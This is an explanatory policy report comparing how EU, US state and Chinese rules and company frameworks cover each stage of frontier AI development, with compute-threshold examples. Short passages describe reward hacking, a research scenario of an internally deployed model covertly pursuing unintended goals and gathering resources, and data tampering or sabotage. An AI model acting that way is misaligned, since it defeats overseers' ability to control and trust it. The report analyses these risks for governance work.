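# Which stages of frontier AI development are covered by laws, standards and company safety frameworks

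## What are the stages, and when does a rule cover one?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A company develops one in stages: it chooses the data, runs a long first round of training, trains the model further, uses it internally, releases it to customers, and keeps changing it afterwards. Since 2024, the European Union and three American states have enacted laws on these models. Companies have also published their own safety policies and made pledges to governments. Many of the resulting duties begin at release. But some of the harms that worry legislators, such as theft of the model or loss of control over it, can happen before release, so it matters which other stages the rules cover and how strongly.

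### One model, six stages

Heron is an imaginary model. Its maker earns more than $500 million a year, trains Heron with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and plans to sell it in Europe and across the United States, so every law described below could apply.

Heron's development begins with data selection. Staff gather text, code and images from the web and from licensed archives, remove low-quality material, and decide how much weight to give each kind. They also use older models to write and sort some of the data. Hardly anyone outside the data team sees the mixture, and mistakes are easy to miss. If the filters let through detailed protocols for growing a dangerous pathogen, Heron may learn them, and later training may only discourage it from repeating them.

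The next stage is pretraining, which is usually the largest training run. Over weeks or months, thousands of chips adjust Heron's weights, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. The engineers can watch the run's progress, but if the company rents its chips, the cloud provider may see little beyond how much computing the run uses. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model without having paid to train it, so theft is a risk from this stage on. Heron may also develop abilities that nobody planned, and the company will find them only if someone tests for them.

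In post-training, the company turns a system that continues text into one that follows instructions, refuses some requests and works through long tasks. It uses both worked examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well. A badly designed reward can teach Heron to score well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The company may also keep a version with few guardrails for its own experiments, which would be an attractive target for theft. Outside testers sometimes first get access to the model at this stage. The EU's Code of Practice recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release, according to a summary of the frontier laws by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

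Then people inside the company start using Heron for real work. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that developed it. The internal version may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the one customers eventually get, and the company has a strong incentive to use it for its most valuable work, AI research. As early as 2024, they note, Google was generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI. They worry most that a model covertly pursuing goals its makers never intended could gather resources while helping to build its successors, or that a company could accumulate a great deal of power before anyone outside noticed. These are scenarios rather than reported cases, and Stix and colleagues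 concede that outsiders have very little information about how companies use their models internally, which is part of their complaint.

In external deployment, or release, Heron's maker offers the model through an app, sells access to other software firms, or posts the weights for download. Customers, rivals and independent researchers can then examine it, and people who want help with a cyberattack or a weapon can try to use it. Release can be gradual. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026, after reports that the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the think tank CSIS.

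The last stage is updates, when the company fine-tunes Heron again, connects it to new tools, or makes it refuse less often in cases where refusals annoyed customers. Users may notice that the product behaves differently without learning what changed. The risk is that the results of safety tests the company ran in March may no longer apply to the model people are using in October.

These stages are kinds of activity, and they can overlap or repeat. Engineers can use a partly trained Heron to write code for the rest of its own training run, so pretraining and internal deployment happen at the same time. After release, the company can train Heron further while customers keep using the older copy, and it can include Heron's output in the training data for the next model. What counts as release is also unclear. Under California's law, a developer that gives a model to a third party primarily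 for evaluation has not "deployed" it. A rule that applies only at one moment can therefore miss much of what happens before and after it.

### Which rules bind, and since when

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this category. Providers of these models have had to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2, 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures, and fine a provider €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for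 GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24.

The Code of Practice, published in 2025, sets out in more detail how a provider can meet the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has declined to sign the Code. METR points out that a company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission that it has another adequate way to comply with the Act.

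California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework (a written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks). Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

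New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but requires more detail in the framework and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California generally allows 15 days. The governor signed it on December 19, 2025 and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

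Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), its new element is that every large developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. The duty to file a disclosure statement with the state and the protections for whistleblowers take effect on January 1, 2027, and the safety framework and audit requirements take effect on January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In December 2026, California's is the only one of the three state laws in operation.

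The major developers adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, before any state required one. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework now risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Standards bodies write technical standards, which are agreed methods for tasks such as managing risk or securing computer systems. These standards are not binding on their own, but they gain force when a law refers to them. SB 53, for example, requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. The EU AI Act goes further by letting a provider use a European harmonised standard to show that it complies with the Act.

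Government pledges are promises that companies make to governments, and no court enforces them. The best known is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which twenty companies signed around the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the United States, five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have agreed to let a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release. An executive order of June 2026 set up a wider scheme to give the government early access to models, which CSIS stresses is also voluntary.

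### Five levels of coverage

A law that "covers" internal deployment could require a company to let inspectors in, or only to write a paragraph. The five levels below distinguish such cases.

| Level | What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | SB 53 lists ten topics for a safety framework, and the choice of training data is not one of them |
| Describe | Set out how it approaches a matter | Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use |
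| Report | Tell a government or the public about a particular model, assessment or event | Under SB 53, a large developer sends California summaries of its internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Act | Do something specific | Signatories of the Code of Practice must put in place security that can stop insiders and outside thieves not backed by a state |
| Outside check | Accept that someone else inspects the work or can stop it | Illinois will require an annual independent audit from 2028 |

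A stage can be at two levels at once, as internal use is in California. The levels measure only what a rule requires. A company may filter its training data very carefully even in a state where no law mentions filtering.

The top level includes very different powers. The Illinois auditor will check whether a developer wrote, published and followed its framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not direct the auditor to judge whether the model is safe, and it gives the auditor no power to delay a release. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and restrict its access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A government can sometimes intervene without a frontier AI law. On June 12, 2026, the US government used an export control directive to block access to Anthropic's Mythos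 and Fable models for people who are not US citizens, according to CSIS.

At the describe level, a framework can mention a stage and still require almost nothing there. Suppose Heron's maker writes in its framework only that a senior researcher considers the risks of internal use "where appropriate". SB 53 requires the company to describe how it approaches those risks, and it has arguably done so. The statute sets no test that Heron must pass before staff begin using it. It does require the company to send the state regular summaries of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, but a company that carries out no assessment would seem to have nothing to summarise.

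That reading may be too generous to the company. A large developer must comply with its framework as well as publish it, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Heron's maker promises to test for sabotage before any internal use, it has to run the test. METR concludes that the Illinois law requires the risk assessments described in a company's framework, because the transparency report at release must summarise them and their results. This seems right, but only for assessments that the company chose to put in its framework, and the company can later rewrite the framework if it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. The promise is enforceable, but the company decides most of what it contains. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is worded somewhat more tightly. It requires a developer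 to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California's law uses only "approaches", so a one-sentence answer would be harder to defend in New York.

*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) makes a serious case for writing laws this way. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Politics also shaped these laws. Drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluators, but legislators removed the requirement before the final text, according to CSIS. An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required the ability to shut a model down. The newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan do not include that duty.

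A rule can also mention a stage for a purpose that has little to do with what happens there. The Code of Practice lists training data among the information that evaluators may need to see, but that provision doesn't limit which data the company may choose. From January 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The word "develop" extends this duty to training, well before release. But the particulars the Act lists for the statement are about the company rather than the model: its names and addresses, its main owners, and three people whom officials can contact.

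## What event makes each law apply?

Frontier AI laws use two kinds of trigger for legal duties. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. The other is the company making the model available to someone else. Compute mostly determines which models and companies a law covers, and certain documents are due when the model becomes available. Some duties can begin early because a company usually knows roughly how much compute it will use well before any customer sees the model.

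### The compute thresholds

The EU's heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can observe a model's capabilities before it exists, so the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still gave that figure on July 27, 2026. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommended raising it to 10^26 because the lower threshold catches too many older models. The Commission can change the figure without a new law.

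The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and METR notes that the AI Office may exempt a model above the line or add one below it. An exemption looks hard to get. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't cite its safeguards, because a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. It would need evidence such as weak benchmark results, or a forecast of them. The Commission can designate a model below the line on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

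Lighter EU duties, mainly on documentation and copyright, apply to general-purpose models of any size. The Commission's rough test for whether a model is general-purpose is 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video.

California, New York and Illinois set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations and, unlike the EU, add a revenue test. Most of their duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory with no products could therefore train a model far above 10^26 and not count as large. In California it would still have to report critical safety incidents and tell the relevant employees about their whistleblower rights, but it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework.

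The state laws also cover companies, whereas the EU presumption applies to individual models. According to METR, SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun training, a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. If Heron's maker crossed that threshold with an earlier model, it is already a frontier developer when its staff start collecting data for Heron.

### What goes into the count

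The EU's compute total is cumulative. Recital 111 lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and the European Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used for reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights directly, and for generating synthetic data that the company keeps private, including data it discards. If an older model generates 100 samples and the team trains on the best ten, the company counts the compute used to generate all 100.

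Generating training text can take a lot of computation. Suppose an older model with 400 billion parameters (another word for weights) writes ten trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Heron's maker keeps one trillion of them. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so writing all ten trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^24 operations. That is four-fifths of the EU threshold before Heron's own training starts.

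The guidelines exclude compute that helps only indirectly, such as compute used for safety tests or for failed experiments that only teach the engineers something. A company can also leave out the compute used to train a reward model, a separate model that scores outputs during reinforcement learning. If it distils a large model into a smaller one, by training the small one to imitate the large one, it doesn't have to count the compute used to train the large one.

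The distillation rule looks like a loophole, since the smaller model can inherit much of the larger one's ability while the company reports far less compute. The company must still count the compute used to generate any private training data. The smaller model wouldn't qualify on its compute count alone, but the Commission can still designate it.

California's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Generating synthetic data isn't on that list. A regulator could argue that it is part of the training run, and a company could argue that it is a separate step done beforehand. For a model near 10^26 operations, whether that compute counts could decide whether the law applies.

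### Heron crosses the lines

Give Heron 4 × 10^11 parameters and 3 × 10^13 tokens of pretraining data, and leave synthetic data aside. For many large language models, a good approximation is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

The company can check this against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieves. If each chip peaks at 989 trillion operations a second and averages half that, Heron would need about 17,000 chips for 100 days.

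If the run proceeds evenly, Heron uses 7.2 × 10^23 operations a day and passes the EU threshold near day 14. It finishes pretraining below the state threshold. The company then uses another 3.5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.07 × 10^26. Heron passes the state threshold about four-fifths of the way through reinforcement learning.

Both laws can apply before those dates because both take account of the company's plans. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*). Companies allocate chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they begin the large pretraining run. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring their compute use in case it rises.

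Suppose Heron's maker settles its compute plan ten days before the run. Its notification is then due by about day 4 of the run. If only compute actually used counted, the deadline would be about day 28.

| Point in Heron's development | Compute so far | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days before pretraining | 0 | The company knows Heron will pass 10^25, and has two weeks to notify | Heron's training has not begun |
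| Pretraining starts | 0 | Heron's lifecycle begins | The company is a frontier developer if it plans to pass 10^26 |
| Day 4 | 2.9 × 10^24 | Notification is due | No change |
| Day 14 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Heron passes the threshold | No change |
| Day 100 | 7.2 × 10^25 | No change | Heron is still below the threshold |
| Four-fifths of the way through reinforcement learning | 1.0 × 10^26 | No change | Heron passes the threshold |

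The California column assumes that no earlier model has already brought the company under SB 53. A run that has only begun cannot have used 10^26 operations, so "begun training" makes sense only if intended compute counts. If the company plans the reinforcement learning from the start, the law applies from the first day of pretraining. If it decides on the extra training only after seeing the pretrained model, the law applies at least 100 days later, even though the two versions of Heron may be identical. This delay gives a first-time developer some reason to keep its plans for later training vague.

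It isn't obvious when a company "knows" its total training compute. Erben and colleagues trace the decision from infrastructure planning, three to twelve months before training, through design work and small trial runs. They propose that the duty apply when the company commits its chips to the run. Their estimates of when that happens range from a few days to four weeks before the run, which shows how little outsiders know about the process.

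The notification contains little more than the compute figure, given to two significant digits, and an explanation of how the provider arrived at it. The Commission learns that a large model is coming before anyone can test what it does, and Erben and colleagues concede that such early information may have limited value for assessing risk. They suggest further submissions when training ends and when the model is final. A company that fails to notify risks a fine, and the Commission can still designate its model as one with systemic risk. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models, while protecting trade secrets.

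The European Commission accepts a compute estimate that the provider judges accurate to within 30 percent. An error of that size hardly matters for Heron in Europe, where its total of 1.07 × 10^26 is more than ten times the threshold, but it could put the true total on either side of the state threshold.

Regulators also rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three civil society groups wrote to EU leaders in November 2026, saying that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations and asking the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. Erben and colleagues propose requiring companies to report both the parameter-based and the hardware-based estimates of compute, so that a mismatch would stand out. Data from cloud providers could serve as a further check, though Erben and colleagues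 doubt that the Act gives officials clear authority to demand it.

### Where a model's life begins

The EU duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies throughout a model's lifecycle, which the European Commission says begins when the large pretraining run starts. Any smaller experimental runs before that do not start the lifecycle. Anything the same company later does to the model, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle.

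Heron's maker has chosen most of the pretraining data by the first day of that run. If its filters let through pathogen protocols, the mistake happened before the lifecycle began, so on the Commission's reading the continuous duty did not apply to it. The duty can still cover the consequences, because providers have to assess the sources of systemic risk, which may lie in a model's development, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A careful assessment could therefore trace a risk back to the data, but by then correcting the mixture might mean restarting a very expensive run. Data chosen later, for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, falls inside the lifecycle.

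The compute used to generate synthetic data counts towards the systemic-risk threshold even if that work ends before the model's lifecycle starts. A model could therefore qualify as a systemic risk partly because its developer generated so much data, even though the developer did not yet have a duty to manage that risk when it decided what the data should contain. Separate EU duties on copyright and on summarising the training content do cover data, and they apply whether or not a model meets the threshold.

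This starting point is the Commission's interpretation. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will enforce the Act according to its own interpretation, so a provider that follows a different one should expect to defend it.

### What counts as release

The EU term for release is "placing on the market". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines it as "the first making available" of a system or model on the Union market. Making available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Free chatbots and weights that anyone can download both qualify. The Commission's examples include copying a model onto a customer's computers, so Heron's maker could place Heron on the market without launching it publicly.

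"Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to the organisation that will use it or "for own use in the Union". The second case sounds like internal deployment, but the definition covers AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. It is harder to say whether a developer's internal use of a model can bring that model under the EU rules.

The state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. One outside customer can be enough, but a testing firm doesn't count under California's evaluation exception.

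The European and American release dates can therefore differ. If a hospital in San Diego starts using Heron in March and French customers get access in June, the company deployed Heron in March and placed it on the EU market in June. If another firm builds Heron into a product and sells that product in the EU, the European Commission regards Heron as placed on the EU market too. Heron's maker is then the responsible provider unless it has clearly excluded use in the EU, in which case the other firm is.

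The Commission expects to hear about Heron around the start of pretraining, which is hard to reconcile with the definitions in Article 3. That article defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". On a literal reading, Heron has no provider before its release and may not be a general-purpose AI model.

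The guidelines avoid this problem by addressing companies that train a model "with a view to" placing it on the market. This reading seems better because Article 52 would make little sense if "will be met" could never refer to an unfinished model. But it makes the duty to notify depend on the company's intentions, so a developer that says it has no plans to place the model on the European market could argue that it doesn't have to notify at all.

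### The case against counting training compute

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that these thresholds assume regulators can find the most capable models by looking for the largest pretraining runs, and that this assumption is weakening. For several years, models improved predictably as companies spent more on pretraining, and only a few rich companies could afford the largest runs. Then developers began to get large gains from "reasoning", in which a model works longer on a problem before answering. If ability comes increasingly from such methods, the thresholds may miss highly capable models, and more companies may be able to reach the frontier. Caputo thinks Article 51 would cover reasoning models only if one stretched its phrase about cumulative training compute "quite far".

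The compute thresholds need little reinterpretation to cover later training. The EU's cumulative count includes it, and California's explicitly includes reinforcement learning. About a third of Heron's compute goes into reinforcement learning, and Heron would not have reached the state threshold without it. Caputo wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, and the objection would be much stronger against a law that counted only pretraining.

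The objection is stronger for compute spent when people use the model. Recital 111 refers to activities that improve a model "prior to deployment", and California counts training and modifications. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations would fall just under the EU line. If, a year after release, its maker lets it work on each problem for hours and gives it better tools, it may do things it couldn't do before, but its training total will be the same. This wouldn't affect whether Heron is covered, since it is already above both thresholds, but it leaves a gap for models that start below them.

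Erben and colleagues accept much of this, writing that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. They describe two ways the threshold could fail. Companies might keep reusing an old base model and improve it through later training that uses little compute, or better algorithms might produce the same capability with much less compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of the first and regarded the second as the more pressing problem.

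The paper defends using compute because a company can estimate it before training and outsiders have some means of checking it, whereas a benchmark score requires a model to test. It proposes using the threshold only to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models for closer scrutiny, not to measure how dangerous they are.

They worry that the EU threshold covers too many models, while Caputo worries that it will miss important ones. Both can be right, because as methods improve, a fixed threshold will cover more and more large, outdated models and miss smaller, more capable ones. Raising or lowering the threshold fixes one of these problems but worsens the other.

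The EU's power to designate individual models addresses the second problem better, provided the Commission finds out about them. A provider whose model stays under the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission, which would have to rely on its scientific panel, public test results or its own inquiries. California's legislators also foresaw this difficulty. In the findings of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, but said only that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

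## Do any rules govern the choice of training data?

Several rules govern the choice of training data, but mostly for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. In Europe and California, developers must describe their training data, mainly so that copyright holders, customers and people whose personal details are in it can protect their interests. Chinese rules go further and direct developers to reject sources with too much unlawful content. None of these laws expressly requires a company to remove text because a model could learn a dangerous skill from it, though the EU's Code of Practice mentions filtering as one way to reduce risk.

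### Three reasons to regulate data

Copyright and privacy rules protect the people whose work or personal details a company copies. The harm they address is the copying or use itself, regardless of what the model can do afterwards. Rules on illegal or biased content focus more on output, because a model trained on abuse images or prejudiced hiring records may reproduce the images or the prejudice. Rules about dangerous capability would have to cover text that is often lawful, accurate and useful to scientists.

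Suppose Heron's maker licenses an archive of virology journals from their publisher. The papers contain almost no personal data and are all legal to print, but a few describe in detail how to make a pathogen spread more easily. The archive would pass any check for copyright, privacy or illegal content, and Heron would still learn those methods.

| Rule | Main reason | When it applies | Who sees the result | Must the developer leave anything out? |
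|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Copyright, privacy, some illegal content | By the time the model is on the EU market | Anyone | No |
| EU technical documentation | General oversight, including bias | Kept up to date and supplied on request | AI Office and national authorities | No |
| EU copyright policy | Copyright | Before and during collection | Publishing a summary is optional | Works whose owners have opted out |
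| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Dangerous capability and sabotage | Throughout the model's lifecycle | AI Office | Only if the company chooses filtering as a safeguard |
| California's AB 2013 | Copyright, privacy, consumer information | Before each public release or substantial modification | Anyone | No |
| China's measures and national standard | Unlawful content, copyright, privacy | Before and after collection | Regulators | Sources with more than 5 percent unlawful or "unhealthy" content |

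### What the EU requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the model's training content, even if it offers the model for free. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary, which covers data from pretraining through fine-tuning.

The required detail depends on the source of the data. Heron's maker must name the crawlers it used to scrape the web, give the collection period, describe the kinds of site scraped, and list the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content. It must also identify each public dataset that makes up more than 3 percent of the public data used for that type of content. For the licensed virology archive, it need only confirm that it has a licence and that the material is text. If other models generated some of the training data, it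 must name those already on the market and describe the rest.

The form records quantity very coarsely. It has three bands for text, and the highest starts at 10 trillion tokens, so Heron, with 30 trillion, would fall in the same band as a model trained on 11 trillion. The Commission doesn't ask for the exact mix of sources, because it wants to protect trade secrets about how companies curate their data.

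The template has one box on harmful material, where the provider describes in general terms how it avoided or removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. The Commission calls such measures "advisable" where the data is likely to contain illegal material, so the template itself requires providers to describe their measures but not to remove all illegal content. The Commission also excludes from this box "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". A company could therefore give extra weight to virology papers to make Heron better at biology without having to mention the decision in this box.

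The summary is due by the time the model reaches the EU market, long after the company chose most of the data. If the company later trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that they need not retrain these models, or make them unlearn anything, where that would be impossible or disproportionately burdensome. The AI Office enforces the duty, but it won't check whether a company used particular works.

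*Annex XI* of the AI Act requires a provider to keep a second, private document that is more detailed. It must record where the data came from, how the provider obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered it, and what the provider did to detect unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the provider gives this document to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Firms that build products on the model receive a shorter account, which the European Commission limits to matters such as the type and origin of the data and the curation methods. An official who asked could therefore find out how the virology archive got into Heron's mixture. But the annex doesn't define "unsuitability", so a developer could mention only spam, duplicates and bad scans.

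The copyright duty does require developers to leave some material out. EU law generally allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the rights, and every provider must have a policy for identifying and respecting those reservations. The copyright chapter of the Code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Copyright* (2025), commits signatories to setting out their policy in a single document, making someone responsible for it, and collecting only lawfully accessible works when they crawl the web. A newspaper can therefore keep its articles out of Heron's training data whatever they contain, but the Act gives a biosecurity agency no similar way to keep out a pathogen protocol.

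### Filtering in the Code's safety chapter

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* addresses dangerous capability in its other main chapter, on safety (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). That chapter lists "filtering and cleaning training data" first among eight possible safety measures. Its example is data that could give a model bad habits, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how an answer was reached, rather than weapons knowledge. Signatories must take "appropriate" measures, but they may choose others from the list or devise their own.

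In some cases this could still come close to a duty to filter. The safeguards have to withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning, and the company must take account of how it will release the model. If Heron's maker posts the weights for download, users can train away the model's refusals, and the company can't monitor their prompts. Filtering the training data might then be one of the few safeguards that still work. Signatories also promise to proceed with development or release only if they find the remaining risk acceptable, which would rule out releasing a model trained on unfiltered data if no other safeguard were good enough. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the Commission's scrutiny, so whether it has to filter depends first on its own judgement.

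The Code is firmer about sabotage. Signatories check training data for signs of tampering, or get the same protection another way, unless their model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. They also give the AI Office a high-level description of the training data in the Model Report, which is due before the model goes on the market. These measures are slightly weakened because much of the data selection happens before the model's lifecycle begins.

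### California's disclosure law in court

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites. Since January 1, 2026, they have had to do this before making a system or a substantial modification publicly available to Californians, according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024). The law has no compute or revenue threshold and applies to systems released since the start of 2022, but it doesn't cover models kept inside the company.

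The documentation must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range will do), whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected it, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The topic closest to the safety question is whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and for what purpose. Heron's maker would probably comply on that topic by writing that it removed low-quality and harmful material to improve the product.

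Early disclosures have been broad. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The statute sets no penalty of its own, but Popular AI reports that a legislative committee identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement.

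xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013. It argues that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the wording is too vague, and that revealing trade secrets would amount to an unconstitutional taking of property. Even a partial list of sources, in its view, could tell rivals what data to collect. California replies that these are factual product disclosures, that they help people compare systems and trace possible biases, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

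In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The lawyer Loring (2026) stresses that the court found only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not that the law is constitutional. According to Popular AI, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision as of November 28. The duty remains in force while the appeal is pending.

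Some AI researchers and two organisations have defended the law on safety grounds. Their brief, described in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), argues that nobody can meaningfully assess a generative model without basic information about its training data. For example, undisclosed data can include the questions from a test that the model later appears to pass. This is a good argument for disclosure, but a summary as general as OpenAI's wouldn't reveal such a problem. The law requires very little disclosure, which is California's best defence in court but also the main reason to doubt the law's value for safety.

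The case could matter more for other laws than for AB 2013. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undermine AI transparency laws across the country. SB 53 also relies heavily on requiring companies to publish information.

### China's sampling test

Chinese law regulates the contents of training data directly. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to use lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Providers must also take steps to prevent discrimination when they select data. If regulators inspect a service, the provider has to explain the source, size and type of its training data. These rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they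 don't cover a company that only develops or uses a model internally.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets a test for meeting the general duties. Developers should sample a source before collecting from it, and should not collect it if more than 5 percent of the content is unlawful or "unhealthy". They should check again after collection and not train on a source that fails. The standard, which took effect in November 2025, is formally voluntary, but regulators can use it when assessing a service before its public launch.

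An earlier technical document from 2024 also required checks on the training data as a whole. Human reviewers had to examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and 96 percent had to pass. Software had to examine at least a tenth of the data, and 98 percent of that sample had to pass.

Of these rules, only the Chinese one sets a numerical limit on content before training begins, which shows that a government can write such a limit. But much of the content Chinese authorities consider unlawful is political, such as incitement to subvert the state. The category also includes terrorism and pornography. A legal virology paper would normally pass. Even if regulators added pathogen protocols to the list, an archive in which one paper in a hundred contained them would be well under the 5 percent limit.

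### What happens when developers filter

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological threats filtered out and some without filtering. Their filters combined a list of suspect terms with a trained classifier and added less than 1 percent to the training compute. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

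The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biothreat text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models protected by existing post-training methods. This matters most when weights are downloadable or stolen, because anyone who has the weights can train away a refusal much more easily than they can add knowledge the model never had.

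Anthropic's experiment gave a more modest result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and pretrained models on what was left. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance:

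(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33 percent

The filtered model showed no significant loss on harmless tasks. But the unfiltered model was already weak on this test, so the result provides little evidence of how filtering would affect a model that could help someone build a weapon.

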